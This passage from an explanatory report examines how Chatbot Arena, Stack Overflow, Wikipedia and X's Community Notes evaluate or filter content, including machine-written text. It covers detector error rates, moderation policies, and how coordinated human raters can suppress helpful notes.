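The model improved greatly on prompts like Arena's, while its general knowledge stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Arena objected that another model, GPT-4o, had judged the ArenaHard replies rather than people. This is a serious limitation because, although ArenaHard's rankings usually match Arena's closely, that does not prove the trained model would gain as much with human voters.

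Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the questions people asked when it was active. For example, Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early could not benefit from the change. Arena weights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others, but this does not add new votes for models that visitors no longer see.

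### Ownership and rules in 2026

The project became a company in April 2025 and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, an encyclopedia article. Its legal name is Arena Intelligence. SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) that the company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. According to the research firm Sacra, Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026.

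Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI labs it ranks. When the founders announced the company, LMArena wrote that staying neutral would be essential to its success. A ranking that readers stopped trusting would be worth little to customers, but the company also has a reason not to upset the labs that pay it.

Arena's rules now address what happened with Llama 4. A company that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly promise to release it within two weeks. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, states that Arena will remove a model if the released version differs from the one tested.

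Arena has adopted only some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | Gives private results only to the company |
| Set a strict limit on private versions | Allows multiple versions if the site has room |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | Has no such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually gives public models equal chances, with some adjustments |
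| List every retired model | Keeps a public list |

In September 2025, the policy on choosing pairs made models with higher scores appear more often (LMArena, 2025), but it has since changed. Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" since September 2025, until the model collects enough new votes after release. This deals with scores that were high by luck, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried.

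Arena has also tightened its checks on votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied other filters more consistently, including one for replies that give away a model's identity. In May it started counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles, and found two new biases: people favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena corrected for both as it had for style, by adding features to the formula.

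Arena has started to rely less on votes for AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. These signals can also mislead. Until September, one gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, but none for getting the task right the first time.

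## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, volunteers reviewing machine-written text

Volunteers on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, often have to guess whether a machine wrote the text they review, because people post chatbot text under their own names. Producing an answer or an article this way takes seconds, while checking it can take a volunteer an hour. Both sites now let volunteers remove machine-written text whether or not it is correct. This saves a lot of checking, but volunteers must then identify machine-written text, which is hard.

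### Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

Stack Overflow users vote each answer up or down. The best-rated answers appear near the top, and authors earn reputation points from upvotes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 5 December, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it, at first temporarily. According to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers were wrong so often that they were "substantially harmful" to people looking for correct answers. Vice described the answers as convincing but often incorrect.

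Users had posted thousands of ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow within days, and someone who knew the subject would have had to read each one in detail, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. *Stack Overflow temporarily bans answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot* describes the volunteers who normally maintain the site's quality as "swamped".

Suppose it takes one minute to copy a question into ChatGPT and post the reply, and an expert needs ten minutes to check whether the code works. One person posting for an hour then creates ten hours of work for experts.

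Voting was too slow to deal with this. An answer goes online at once, so the person who asked may use it before anybody votes. Many voters probably read code without running it, and an answer that looks right can get an early upvote. That upvote may attract others, as Muchnik and colleagues found with comments on a news site. The points system also favored people who posted, because an upvote gives an author ten points and a downvote takes away only two. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes still leaves its author two points ahead.

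Under the ban, moderators could remove an answer because ChatGPT had written it, and no longer had to show that it was wrong. The policy post by Stack Overflow (2022) allows sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". A moderator who knows nothing about a programming language can still notice that one account has posted ten long, polished answers in fifteen minutes. The ban discards some correct answers, but the loss is probably small because anyone can ask ChatGPT directly.

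The ban's effect is hard to measure. *Unraveling the Impact* compares changes on Stack Overflow with changes on Reddit over the same period, so that anything affecting both sites equally cancels out. Stack Overflow users wrote their answers differently after the ban. But the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so there was almost no time when ChatGPT was available but not banned on Stack Overflow. The result therefore depends heavily on whether ChatGPT would have affected both sites in the same way without the ban.

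### The moderators' strike of 2023

Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites owned by one company. By June 2023, the company had told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts they suspected a chatbot had written. People called this the "self-admission" policy because it left moderators little to act on besides a user's confession.

Many moderators went on strike on 5 June. In an open letter, they called the new rule a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content and warned that it would fill the sites with false information and plagiarism.

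The company worried that moderators were suspending innocent users. Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, said it had tested programs meant to detect ChatGPT's writing and found an "alarmingly high rate of false positives", according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). He added that suspensions of people with few or no earlier posts had risen sharply where moderators used these tools, and that some of those suspended had written their posts themselves.

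The rise in suspensions is weak evidence of mistaken suspensions. Someone who wants to post ChatGPT answers for points may well open a new account, so correct suspensions would also fall mostly on new users. A Stack Overflow moderator also disputed that detectors played much part there, writing that most or all of the site's moderators had not relied on them at all. But the company's concern was reasonable, because a newcomer who is wrongly suspended has little reason to come back.

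The two sides also disagreed about how much support the strike had. Beaudette said 22% of moderators had joined. The user Mithical told IT Brew that the strikers made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams. If both were right, the strike stopped much more than 22% of the moderation work.

The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, a summary of research on the strike by Stack Overflow volunteers, traces part of their anger to older conflicts with the company. Communities like Stack Overflow supply text that AI companies train on, get little in return, and then have to clean up what the chatbots produce.

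The strike ended with an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange accepted that moderators could remove a post based on one strong indicator, or several weaker ones, that a chatbot wrote it.

Several weak signs can be enough when combined. Suppose 1,000 new users each post an answer, and 100 of them used a chatbot. A detector that catches 80% of the chatbot answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 80 users who used a chatbot and 45 who didn't. If moderators suspended everyone flagged, more than a third of the suspensions would be mistakes. Now suppose they also require a second sign, which appears in 60% of the chatbot answers and 5% of the others. They would suspend 48 users who used a chatbot and about two who didn't.

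This calculation assumes the signs are independent. Someone who learned formal English as a second language might show both, in which case the second sign would offer much less protection.

The agreement began with a short, strict list of approved indicators, which Stack Exchange expected to grow. The list is secret because the moderators asked the company not to publish it, though the company was willing to, according to comments on the official announcement by Stack Exchange (2023). Secrecy makes the rule harder to evade, but it also means an innocent user can't see or dispute the evidence. The company did publish the earlier instructions it had given moderators privately, and Beaudette apologised for how some of the wording had come across.

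Stack Overflow's ban was still in force in April 2026. It covers everything users post except the text on their own profiles.

### How Wikipedia reviews new text

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on volunteers to find the bad ones afterwards. Review happens in several stages:

1. Programs look at each edit. An edit filter checks it against a list of conditions, and ClueBot NG, a program based on a neural network, looks for likely vandalism. Since 2015, a service known as ORES has also scored edits for quality.
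2. Patrollers, volunteers who watch recent changes and new pages, read the edits that look suspicious and undo the bad ones.
3. Administrators can delete a page at once if it clearly breaks certain rules. For less obvious cases, any editor can propose a deletion, which goes ahead if nobody objects, or start a discussion that normally lasts seven days.

Scoring helps patrollers find harmful edits faster. If 50 of 1,000 edits are harmful and the scoring program ranks 45 of those among the 100 most suspicious, patrollers can find 90% of the harmful edits by reading 10% of the total. Scoring probably helps less with chatbot text, because vandals often swear or delete whole paragraphs, while a chatbot writes tidy prose with footnotes, and its errors appear only when someone checks the sources.

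Programs were writing Wikipedia articles long before chatbots did. In 2002 a program called rambot turned census data into short articles on American towns. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that programs wrote more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. One user generated over a million articles for the Egyptian Arabic edition, though their quality is disputed.

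Wikipedia requires human approval and supervision for such programs. If a program fills in a fixed sentence with a town's name and population, a reviewer can check the sentence and the data once and know roughly what thousands of articles will look like. NELL's researchers similarly saved time by checking rules instead of facts. A chatbot writes each article differently and can make a new mistake in each, so approving ten of its articles doesn't reliably show whether the next one is accurate.

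### Fast deletion of unreviewed pages

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete certain machine-written pages without a discussion. Before this, a page that took a minute to generate could stay online throughout a week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor argued that volunteers need to be able to remove bogus content as fast as people can generate it.

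The rule, known as G15, at first applied to pages that a chatbot had written and that nobody had properly reviewed. It relied on two kinds of evidence:

- text that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", which anyone who had read the page would have removed
- made-up or nonsensical citations

Editors also keep a long public list of weaker signs, including curly quotation marks, too many em dashes, the word "moreover" and promotional adjectives such as "breathtaking". Administrators cannot quickly delete a page on these signs alone, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Many people use em dashes, so they are weaker evidence of machine writing than an opening message addressed to the article's own author, which hardly anyone would write by hand.

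Unlike Stack Overflow's moderators, Wikipedia's editors publish what they look for. Their advice page on signs of AI writing warns volunteers not to treat the signs as the problem itself. Removing the curly quotation marks from a page full of false claims only makes those claims harder to find.

### Wikipedia's rules in 2026

English Wikipedia expanded its rules on machine-written text in several steps. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a very short guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It did not cover using them to add paragraphs to existing articles.

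On 20 March 2026, editors closed that gap by a vote of 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*. Many had seen the November guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Workload seems to have been an important reason for the change. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor saying that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

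Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they check the result and the model adds no new content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. Editors can't punish anyone based on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

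These rules apply only to the English edition. The German edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, which almost two-thirds of voters supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the Korean edition, notes that rules have developed unevenly across languages.

By October 2026, editors had also retitled G15 from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The new title fits the March ban, under which reading a generated article before posting it no longer makes it acceptable. In September, English Wikipedia added a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing hidden chatbot markers. The warning takes no volunteer's time and reaches the author before anyone else has to deal with the text.

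### Removing everything one editor added

Checking a prolific editor's contributions one by one can take weeks. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in place by June 2026, lets volunteers undo them without reading each one. It has three main conditions:

1. The editor is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or is the subject of a discussion in which other editors agreed on removal.
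2. If the editor is blocked, enough time has passed for an appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
3. The edits match the timing and pattern of others that a machine very likely wrote.

Anyone may restore the removed text but must first check all of it against its sources. If the editor was the only significant author of an article, volunteers can propose deleting it. An administrator deletes it after five days if the conditions hold and nobody has objected.

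This shifts the slow work from volunteers to whoever wants the text back. Before, a volunteer could spend an hour disproving a paragraph that a chatbot user had added in a minute, but now the volunteer can remove it just as quickly.

The rule starts with a user's record and then moves to the individual contributions, like the filter that did best in most of Ju and colleagues' troll tests. The rule can still remove honest work. An editor who used a chatbot for 50 paragraphs may have written another 20 by hand in the same month, and those could be removed too. They will be restored only if someone checks them.

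### How much new text is machine-written

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) gives the best-known estimate for Wikipedia, from August 2024. Researchers ran detection programs on about 3,000 new English articles and concluded that a machine had written around 5% of them. They also tested articles from before March 2022, which a modern chatbot could not have written, and subtracted the share of these that a detector flagged from the share of new articles it flagged. For example, if a detector flags 6% of new articles and 1% of old ones, the estimate is 5%.

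The researchers present the result as a minimum. Subtraction corrects for false alarms but not for machine-written articles that the detectors missed. False alarms may be unusually common among old Wikipedia articles, because some detectors rely on language models trained on Wikipedia and may flag text from that training data as machine-written. In that case the researchers subtracted too much. The detectors were designed mainly for English, so the figures for French, German and Italian are less certain.

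Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports a more recent count. The organization, which trains about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 3,078 articles that its participants had worked on. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. The participants had received training, so the figure may not hold for newcomers in general.

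Estimates for the whole web are far higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites one study in which nearly half of a random sample of English pages were mainly machine-written, and another in which about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive by mid-2025 were machine-written or machine-assisted. These studies used different samples and definitions, so their results can't be compared directly with each other or with Wikipedia's 5% figure, which is also two years old. But Wikipedia's volunteers delete a lot of this material, and most websites have nobody who does.

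### How often detectors err

Detectors miss a good deal of machine-written text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as producing AI text. Pangram classified 72 as AI-generated and GPTZero 73, so each missed about 30% if a machine wrote all 105, which the researchers could not confirm.

Using both detectors would help less than expected. Together, they left 23 of the 105 articles (22%) unflagged. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed only about ten. Either the detectors tend to miss the same articles, or people wrote some of the 23.

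AI-text detectors can also disagree about which texts are machine-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and half as human. GPTZero labelled 490 of Pangram's 500 human articles as human, but it also labelled 108 of the 500 AI-generated ones as human. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the test can't show which detector was right about those 108.

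If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct its count. The standard method, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* calls the Rogan–Gladen correction, is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of human-written ones that it flags by mistake. Wiki Education's figures show how much the false alarm rate matters. Suppose Pangram detects 69% of machine-written articles, as in the test on 105 websites' articles:

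| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated share written by machine | Human-written articles among the 178 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2% | 3 |
| 1% | 7.0% | 29 |
| 3% | 4.2% | 88 |

The estimated share only doubles between the last row and the first, but the number of wrongly accused people rises from 3 to 88. A detector good enough to measure a trend may therefore be much too unreliable to justify punishing individuals. Error rates also vary with language and text length, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured them separately for English and other languages and for different lengths.

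### People are not much better

Human readers also struggle to tell machine-written text from human writing. In one study of German theses, cited in Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, people correctly identified 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones. In another study, a group of expert readers identified 90% of the machine-written texts and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for machine writing, while people who rarely used chatbots did only slightly better than chance.

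If a machine had written only 5% of new Wikipedia articles, even the experts would make many mistakes. Of 1,000 articles, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 31. The readers of German theses would correctly flag about 29 and wrongly flag 342. These errors are a strong argument for requiring strict evidence, as G15 does, and for ignoring detector scores, which editors may not use as grounds for deletion under G15.

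Volunteers can often check the text itself instead of trying to determine whether a machine wrote it. Wiki Education's staff did this with the 178 flagged articles and found that more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real sources that looked relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem, so the articles needed fixing no matter who wrote them.

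About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing those 178 articles. The organization estimates that the review took far longer than the participants had spent writing them. A patroller with hundreds of new pages to check can't do the same, so editors keep looking for quick signs of AI writing even though the signs are unreliable.

### A backlog and a fast-rejection rule

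Suppose a site receives 120 submissions a day and its reviewers can check 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 30 days, 600 submissions are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest first, something submitted that day will wait six days. After a year, the backlog is 7,300 and the wait is 73 days. The site needs only 20% more reviewers to stop the wait from growing.

Suppose machines wrote 40 of the 120 daily submissions, and 30 of those contain an unmistakable sign, such as a message from the chatbot to its user. A new rule lets reviewers reject these 30 on sight, in a tenth of the time a full review takes. This cuts the daily work from 120 full reviews to the equivalent of 93. Reviewers can then clear the existing backlog in about 66 days if it contains the same mix of submissions.

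The reviewers might also want to reject anything that sounds like a chatbot wrote it. Suppose this rule rejects 38 of the 40 machine-written submissions, but also 8 of the 80 that people wrote.

| Rule | Rejected quickly per day | Daily work, in full reviews | Human-written items rejected quickly in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Unmistakable signs only | 30 | 93 | 0 |
| Writing style too | 46 | 79 | 240 |

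The broader rule saves another 14 reviews a day, which this site doesn't need, and loses 240 human-written submissions a month. People who write formal or formulaic English, including many who learned it as a second language, are probably most at risk. A narrow rule can also catch legitimate submissions. Someone could write an accurate article, ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, and accidentally paste in the chatbot's opening remark. A citation can also look invented because the writer mistyped a book's ISBN.

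The benefits of the narrow rule may not last. If the people who sent half of those 30 submissions learn to delete the obvious signs, the daily work rises to 106.5 full reviews and the backlog starts growing again. The site would then need more reviewers, a broader rule, or fewer submissions. It could reduce submissions by limiting how many each writer can send in, as Community Notes does for AI writers.

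The calculation also leaves out reviewers who become discouraged. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal agreement that editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Volunteers who keep having to check machine-written text that its submitters put little effort into may quit, which would reduce review capacity as submissions increase.

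### The price of closing the door

A site can also reduce its reviewers' work by making it harder to contribute. Researchers studied this on wikis long before ChatGPT, and they disagree about how much a wiki loses by doing it.

Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw compared contributions to wikis before and after the wikis suddenly began requiring an account to edit. The requirement kept out many bad edits, but most of the edits it prevented were good. It also reduced contributions from people who already had accounts.

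Chau Tran and colleagues found less harm from holding edits back for approval. They studied, across 17 Wikipedia editions, a system that hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until a trusted editor approves them. The system was very effective at keeping bad edits out of sight. It may have led some people without accounts to contribute less, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

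Aaron Halfaker and colleagues were more pessimistic about strict review. They followed newcomers to English Wikipedia over several years and found that well-meaning newcomers increasingly had their first edits rejected, often with the help of automatic tools, and that those who did were more likely to leave. They concluded that the tools built to manage Wikipedia's rapid growth had helped stop that growth.

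These results may conflict less than they seem. A person who meets a registration form hasn't contributed anything yet and can easily give up. Someone whose edit is waiting for approval has already done the work and may still see it published, while someone whose edit has been undone has learned that the effort was wasted. On this reading, a short wait does little harm, and a form or an unexplained rejection does more. This is a guess, because the three teams studied different sites and periods. Halfaker's evidence is also the weakest on cause and effect, since people who make poor first edits might have been more likely to leave anyway.

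Chatbots probably make barriers to editing more useful in one way and less useful in another. When a larger share of submissions is bad, each barrier blocks more bad text for every good edit lost. But a barrier works only if it deters the people it is meant to stop. Creating an account takes a minute, which won't deter someone who plans to post 50 generated paragraphs but may deter a reader who only wanted to correct a date. Approval before publication holds back both people's edits until someone reviews them, so it depends on reviewers having time. If reviewers could check 100 submissions a day but received 120, the short wait that did little harm in Tran's study would soon become a long one.

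Newcomers also need more help with chatbots than experienced editors do. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors described evaluating a chatbot's suggestions, checking them against sources and then editing them. New editors often did not yet have the judgment to do this. They are the most likely to post a generated paragraph in good faith, and English Wikipedia already requires some of them to get an experienced editor's approval before publishing a new article.

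Wiki Education tries to correct participants who submit machine-written text before anyone rejects their work. In the first half of 2026, it ran participants' edits through the detector Pangram and automatically emailed those whose text was flagged, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Staff treat a flag as a reason to check the text, never as proof, so a newcomer who is wrongly flagged receives an unwelcome email but doesn't lose an article or an account.

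## Community Notes on X, how votes are counted and how they can be manipulated

Community Notes contributors on X write short notes, usually with a source, under posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the notes, and a program uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees. Nobody can publish or remove another person's note alone, whereas a single Wikipedia volunteer can undo an edit in seconds.

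Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry rules. A contributor needs a verified phone number, a clean record, and an account active for at least six months. Newcomers can rate notes but can't write them until their score reaches five. The score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't.

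Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. It may later become "Not Helpful" or "Helpful", and X shows Helpful notes to everyone. The status can change again as more ratings come in. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company.

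X publishes the code, notes and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can test this filter in ways they have never been able to test OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Support from people who usually disagree

The pilot version displayed the notes that received the most "helpful" ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues report that this worked badly because contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side. With a simple count, whichever side has more raters can publish notes without anyone else's support.

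X replaced the count with bridging, which requires support from people who usually disagree. It doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The program estimates each person's viewpoint from past ratings, using this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A rater who likes nearly every note has high leniency. The last term raises the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way politically and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after accounting for lenient raters and political sympathy. Chatbot Arena's operators use a similar method to separate the quality of a reply from its length.

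Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and +0.5.

The table compares two invented notes. The overall mean is 0.17, every rater has a leniency of 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either +0.7 or −0.7.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from the positive side | 0.97 | 0.74 |
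| Predicted rating from the negative side | −0.43 | 0.60 |
| Average if nine in ten raters are on the positive side | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Average if the sides are equal | 0.27 | 0.67 |

A real rating can't fall below 0, so −0.43 means that raters on the negative side will almost certainly reject note A. With nine in ten raters on the positive side, A has the higher average and would win a simple vote. But only B qualifies, because A fails both parts of the rule.

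### How the program tells helpful from popular

The program's only input is the ratings, so it has to estimate all the other numbers. It chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. So when either could explain the same votes, the program attributes most of the support to viewpoint.

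Suppose ten contributors, all with a viewpoint of +0.7, rate a note helpful. They may like it because it is good or because it suits their side. If the mean is still 0.17 and the raters' own values stay fixed, the best fit gives the note a helpfulness of about 0.23 and a viewpoint of about 0.81, so X doesn't publish it.

If five of the ten raters have a viewpoint of −0.7 instead, viewpoint can't explain why both sides like the note, so the note's viewpoint drops to 0 and its helpfulness rises to about 0.72. X now publishes the note, even though the ratings haven't changed.

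Under this method, a true correction stays hidden if only one side accepts it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, together with data on political opinions in 13 countries. As their title suggests, they attribute the failure to publish notes on polarizing posts to the design itself, so it can happen without any cheating.

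### Further rules

X has added many rules to the basic one. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official guide from March 2025, describes several of them:

- Raters can tag a note as incorrect. If this tag is unusually common among people whom the program wouldn't expect to use it, the note needs a higher score or can't become Helpful at all.
- A note becomes Not Helpful if both sides clearly dislike it. At least three raters on each side must have rated it, the average can't exceed 0.4 on either side, and the two averages together must average 0.3 or less.
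- X runs the formula separately for established regions, newer regions and certain topics, then combines the results.

Another rule removes unreliable raters. The program first scores the notes using everyone's ratings, then checks how often each rater agreed with the results. In the second round it counts only those who pass. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the guide, gives this formula:

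rater score = (matching ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / eligible ratings

A rating is eligible only if the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation, before the result was known. This stops people from improving their record by voting on old notes. Raters need a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings in total. Someone with 24 matches out of 30 scores 0.80 and passes. If that person had also rated one extremely abusive note helpful, the score would drop to 0.47.

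Contributors who write notes must also have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, or their ratings don't count in the second round.

### Testing the program with known answers

It is hard to measure how many good notes this system misses, because the real data don't show which notes deserved publication. Truong and colleagues therefore invented notes, gave each one a true helpfulness and viewpoint, simulated people rating them, and ran X's code on the ratings to see whether it recovered the right answers.

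Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They gave some notes and raters many more ratings than others, as on X, and adjusted the simulation to roughly match X's mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings.

The study measured four kinds of error. To see how these differ, suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are truly helpful, and the program publishes 150, of which 110 are helpful.

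| Error rate | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Helpful notes that stay unpublished | 90 of 200, or 45% |
| Pollution | Published notes that are unhelpful | 40 of 150, or 27% |
| Infiltration | Unhelpful notes that get published | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Waste | Unpublished notes that are helpful | 90 of 850, or 11% |

The infiltration and waste rates look small here mainly because most notes are unhelpful and most stay unpublished. A company that quoted only those two rates could make a filter look good even though it loses nearly half of the helpful notes.

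The program did very well in an easy test with 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, in which every rater rated every note and the two sides were not strongly divided. Suppression was 1.3%, pollution 7.0%, infiltration 2.7% and waste 0.5%.

The larger simulations were much harder, because the average rater judged fewer than 1% of the notes. Even with only honest raters, suppression was generally above 40%. It exceeded 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. Pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarized. Infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%.

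### What happens when 12% of raters are bad

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who wanted to keep helpful notes off the site. These raters judged unhelpful notes honestly but usually marked helpful ones as not helpful. They didn't coordinate with one another.

When about 12% of raters did this every time, the program published no truly helpful notes (100% suppression), and every note it did publish was unhelpful (100% pollution). When the bad raters did it only about 70% of the time, the same result required a little over 20% of raters. In both cases, dishonest votes made up roughly 12% to 14% of the ratings on helpful notes.

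A rough calculation suggests why so few raters can do so much damage. The highest rating anyone can give a note is 1. In these simulations, the overall mean of 0.17 and an average leniency of 0.25 account for 0.42 of that. This leaves 0.58 for the note's own helpfulness, which the penalty on large values reduces to about 0.50. If 12% of raters vote not helpful, the note's average rating drops to 0.88, and the same calculation gives a helpfulness of 0.40, exactly at the limit.

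The close match is probably partly luck, since the program also re-estimates everyone's leniency and viewpoint. But the calculation explains why the collapse is so sudden. Honest raters already give good and excellent notes nearly the same average, close to 1, so both fall below the limit at about the same point.

### Why the rater filter fails

The filter against unreliable raters removes anyone who agrees with less than about two thirds of the results, so it catches raters who vote against helpful notes when there are few such raters. For example, a bad rater might judge 100 notes, voting against the 40 that are truly helpful and rating the other 60 honestly. As long as those 40 still become Helpful, the rater agrees with only 60% of the results and is removed.

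Once there are enough bad raters, the 40 good notes no longer become Helpful. If they stay undecided, they don't count towards anyone's score, so a bad rater agrees with all 60 remaining results. If they become Not Helpful, a bad rater agrees with all 100 results and an honest rater agrees with only 60, so the filter removes the honest rater.

Meta's experiments with simulated trolls had the same problem. A filter that checks whether raters agree with the result can't detect bad raters who have changed the result.

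A careful saboteur may never be removed. If only 30 of 100 notes are helpful, a saboteur can vote against all 30 and still have 70% agreement.

Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the breakdown of the filter, but they report much the same results in their supplement with the filter switched off. The filter failed to prevent the collapse, but it doesn't seem to have caused it. They also found that when bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

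According to Community Notes, the filter also removes too many ratings for the models for individual topics to make confident predictions, so those models work best without it.

### Hiding notes from one side

Truong and colleagues simulated bad raters who voted only against helpful notes with a particular viewpoint, because someone who wants to protect a politician or a cause has no reason to attack every helpful note.

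This took more people. Suppression of the targeted notes began to rise when about 5% of raters were bad and reached 100% at about 20%. The share of targeted notes that the program published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were almost unaffected.

Bridging probably explains the higher threshold. People who reject only one side's notes look like ordinary partisans, so the program attributes many of their votes to viewpoint. But if there are enough of these people, it can no longer distinguish their votes from those an unhelpful note would receive.

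Divisions among honest raters made the attack easier. Bad raters needed to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the raters were and which notes they chose to rate. The system was most resistant when raters had moderate views and chose notes without regard to viewpoint.

A targeted attack is also easier to notice, because one side suddenly gets fewer notes published. But X would need to know which notes belong to which side, and Truong and colleagues found that the program's estimates of viewpoint become less accurate during an attack. They suggest checking viewpoint by an independent method.

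### What a simulation can show

The simulation is strong evidence that the formula can fail, because the formula fails on artificial data that follow its own assumptions. Real people disagree about more than one thing, and a single number for viewpoint can't describe all their disagreements.

It gives much weaker evidence of how often the real system fails. Truong and colleagues matched the real mix of ratings, but many different settings produced the same mix. For example, they can't determine from X's data how much honest raters vary in leniency, although this variation alone could push suppression above 80%.

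The error rates also count small mistakes the same as large ones. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.41 counts as helpful and one with 0.39 as unhelpful, although readers would hardly notice the difference. In the mildest of the large simulations, between 30% and 40% of published notes counted as unhelpful, but published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. Many of the unhelpful ones had probably just missed a limit or were too one-sided. With 25% coordinated bad raters, the gap in helpfulness for targeted notes grew to 55%.

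The simulated saboteurs also had an unrealistic advantage, because they always knew which notes were truly helpful. Real saboteurs have to guess and would sometimes waste votes on notes that were going to fail anyway.

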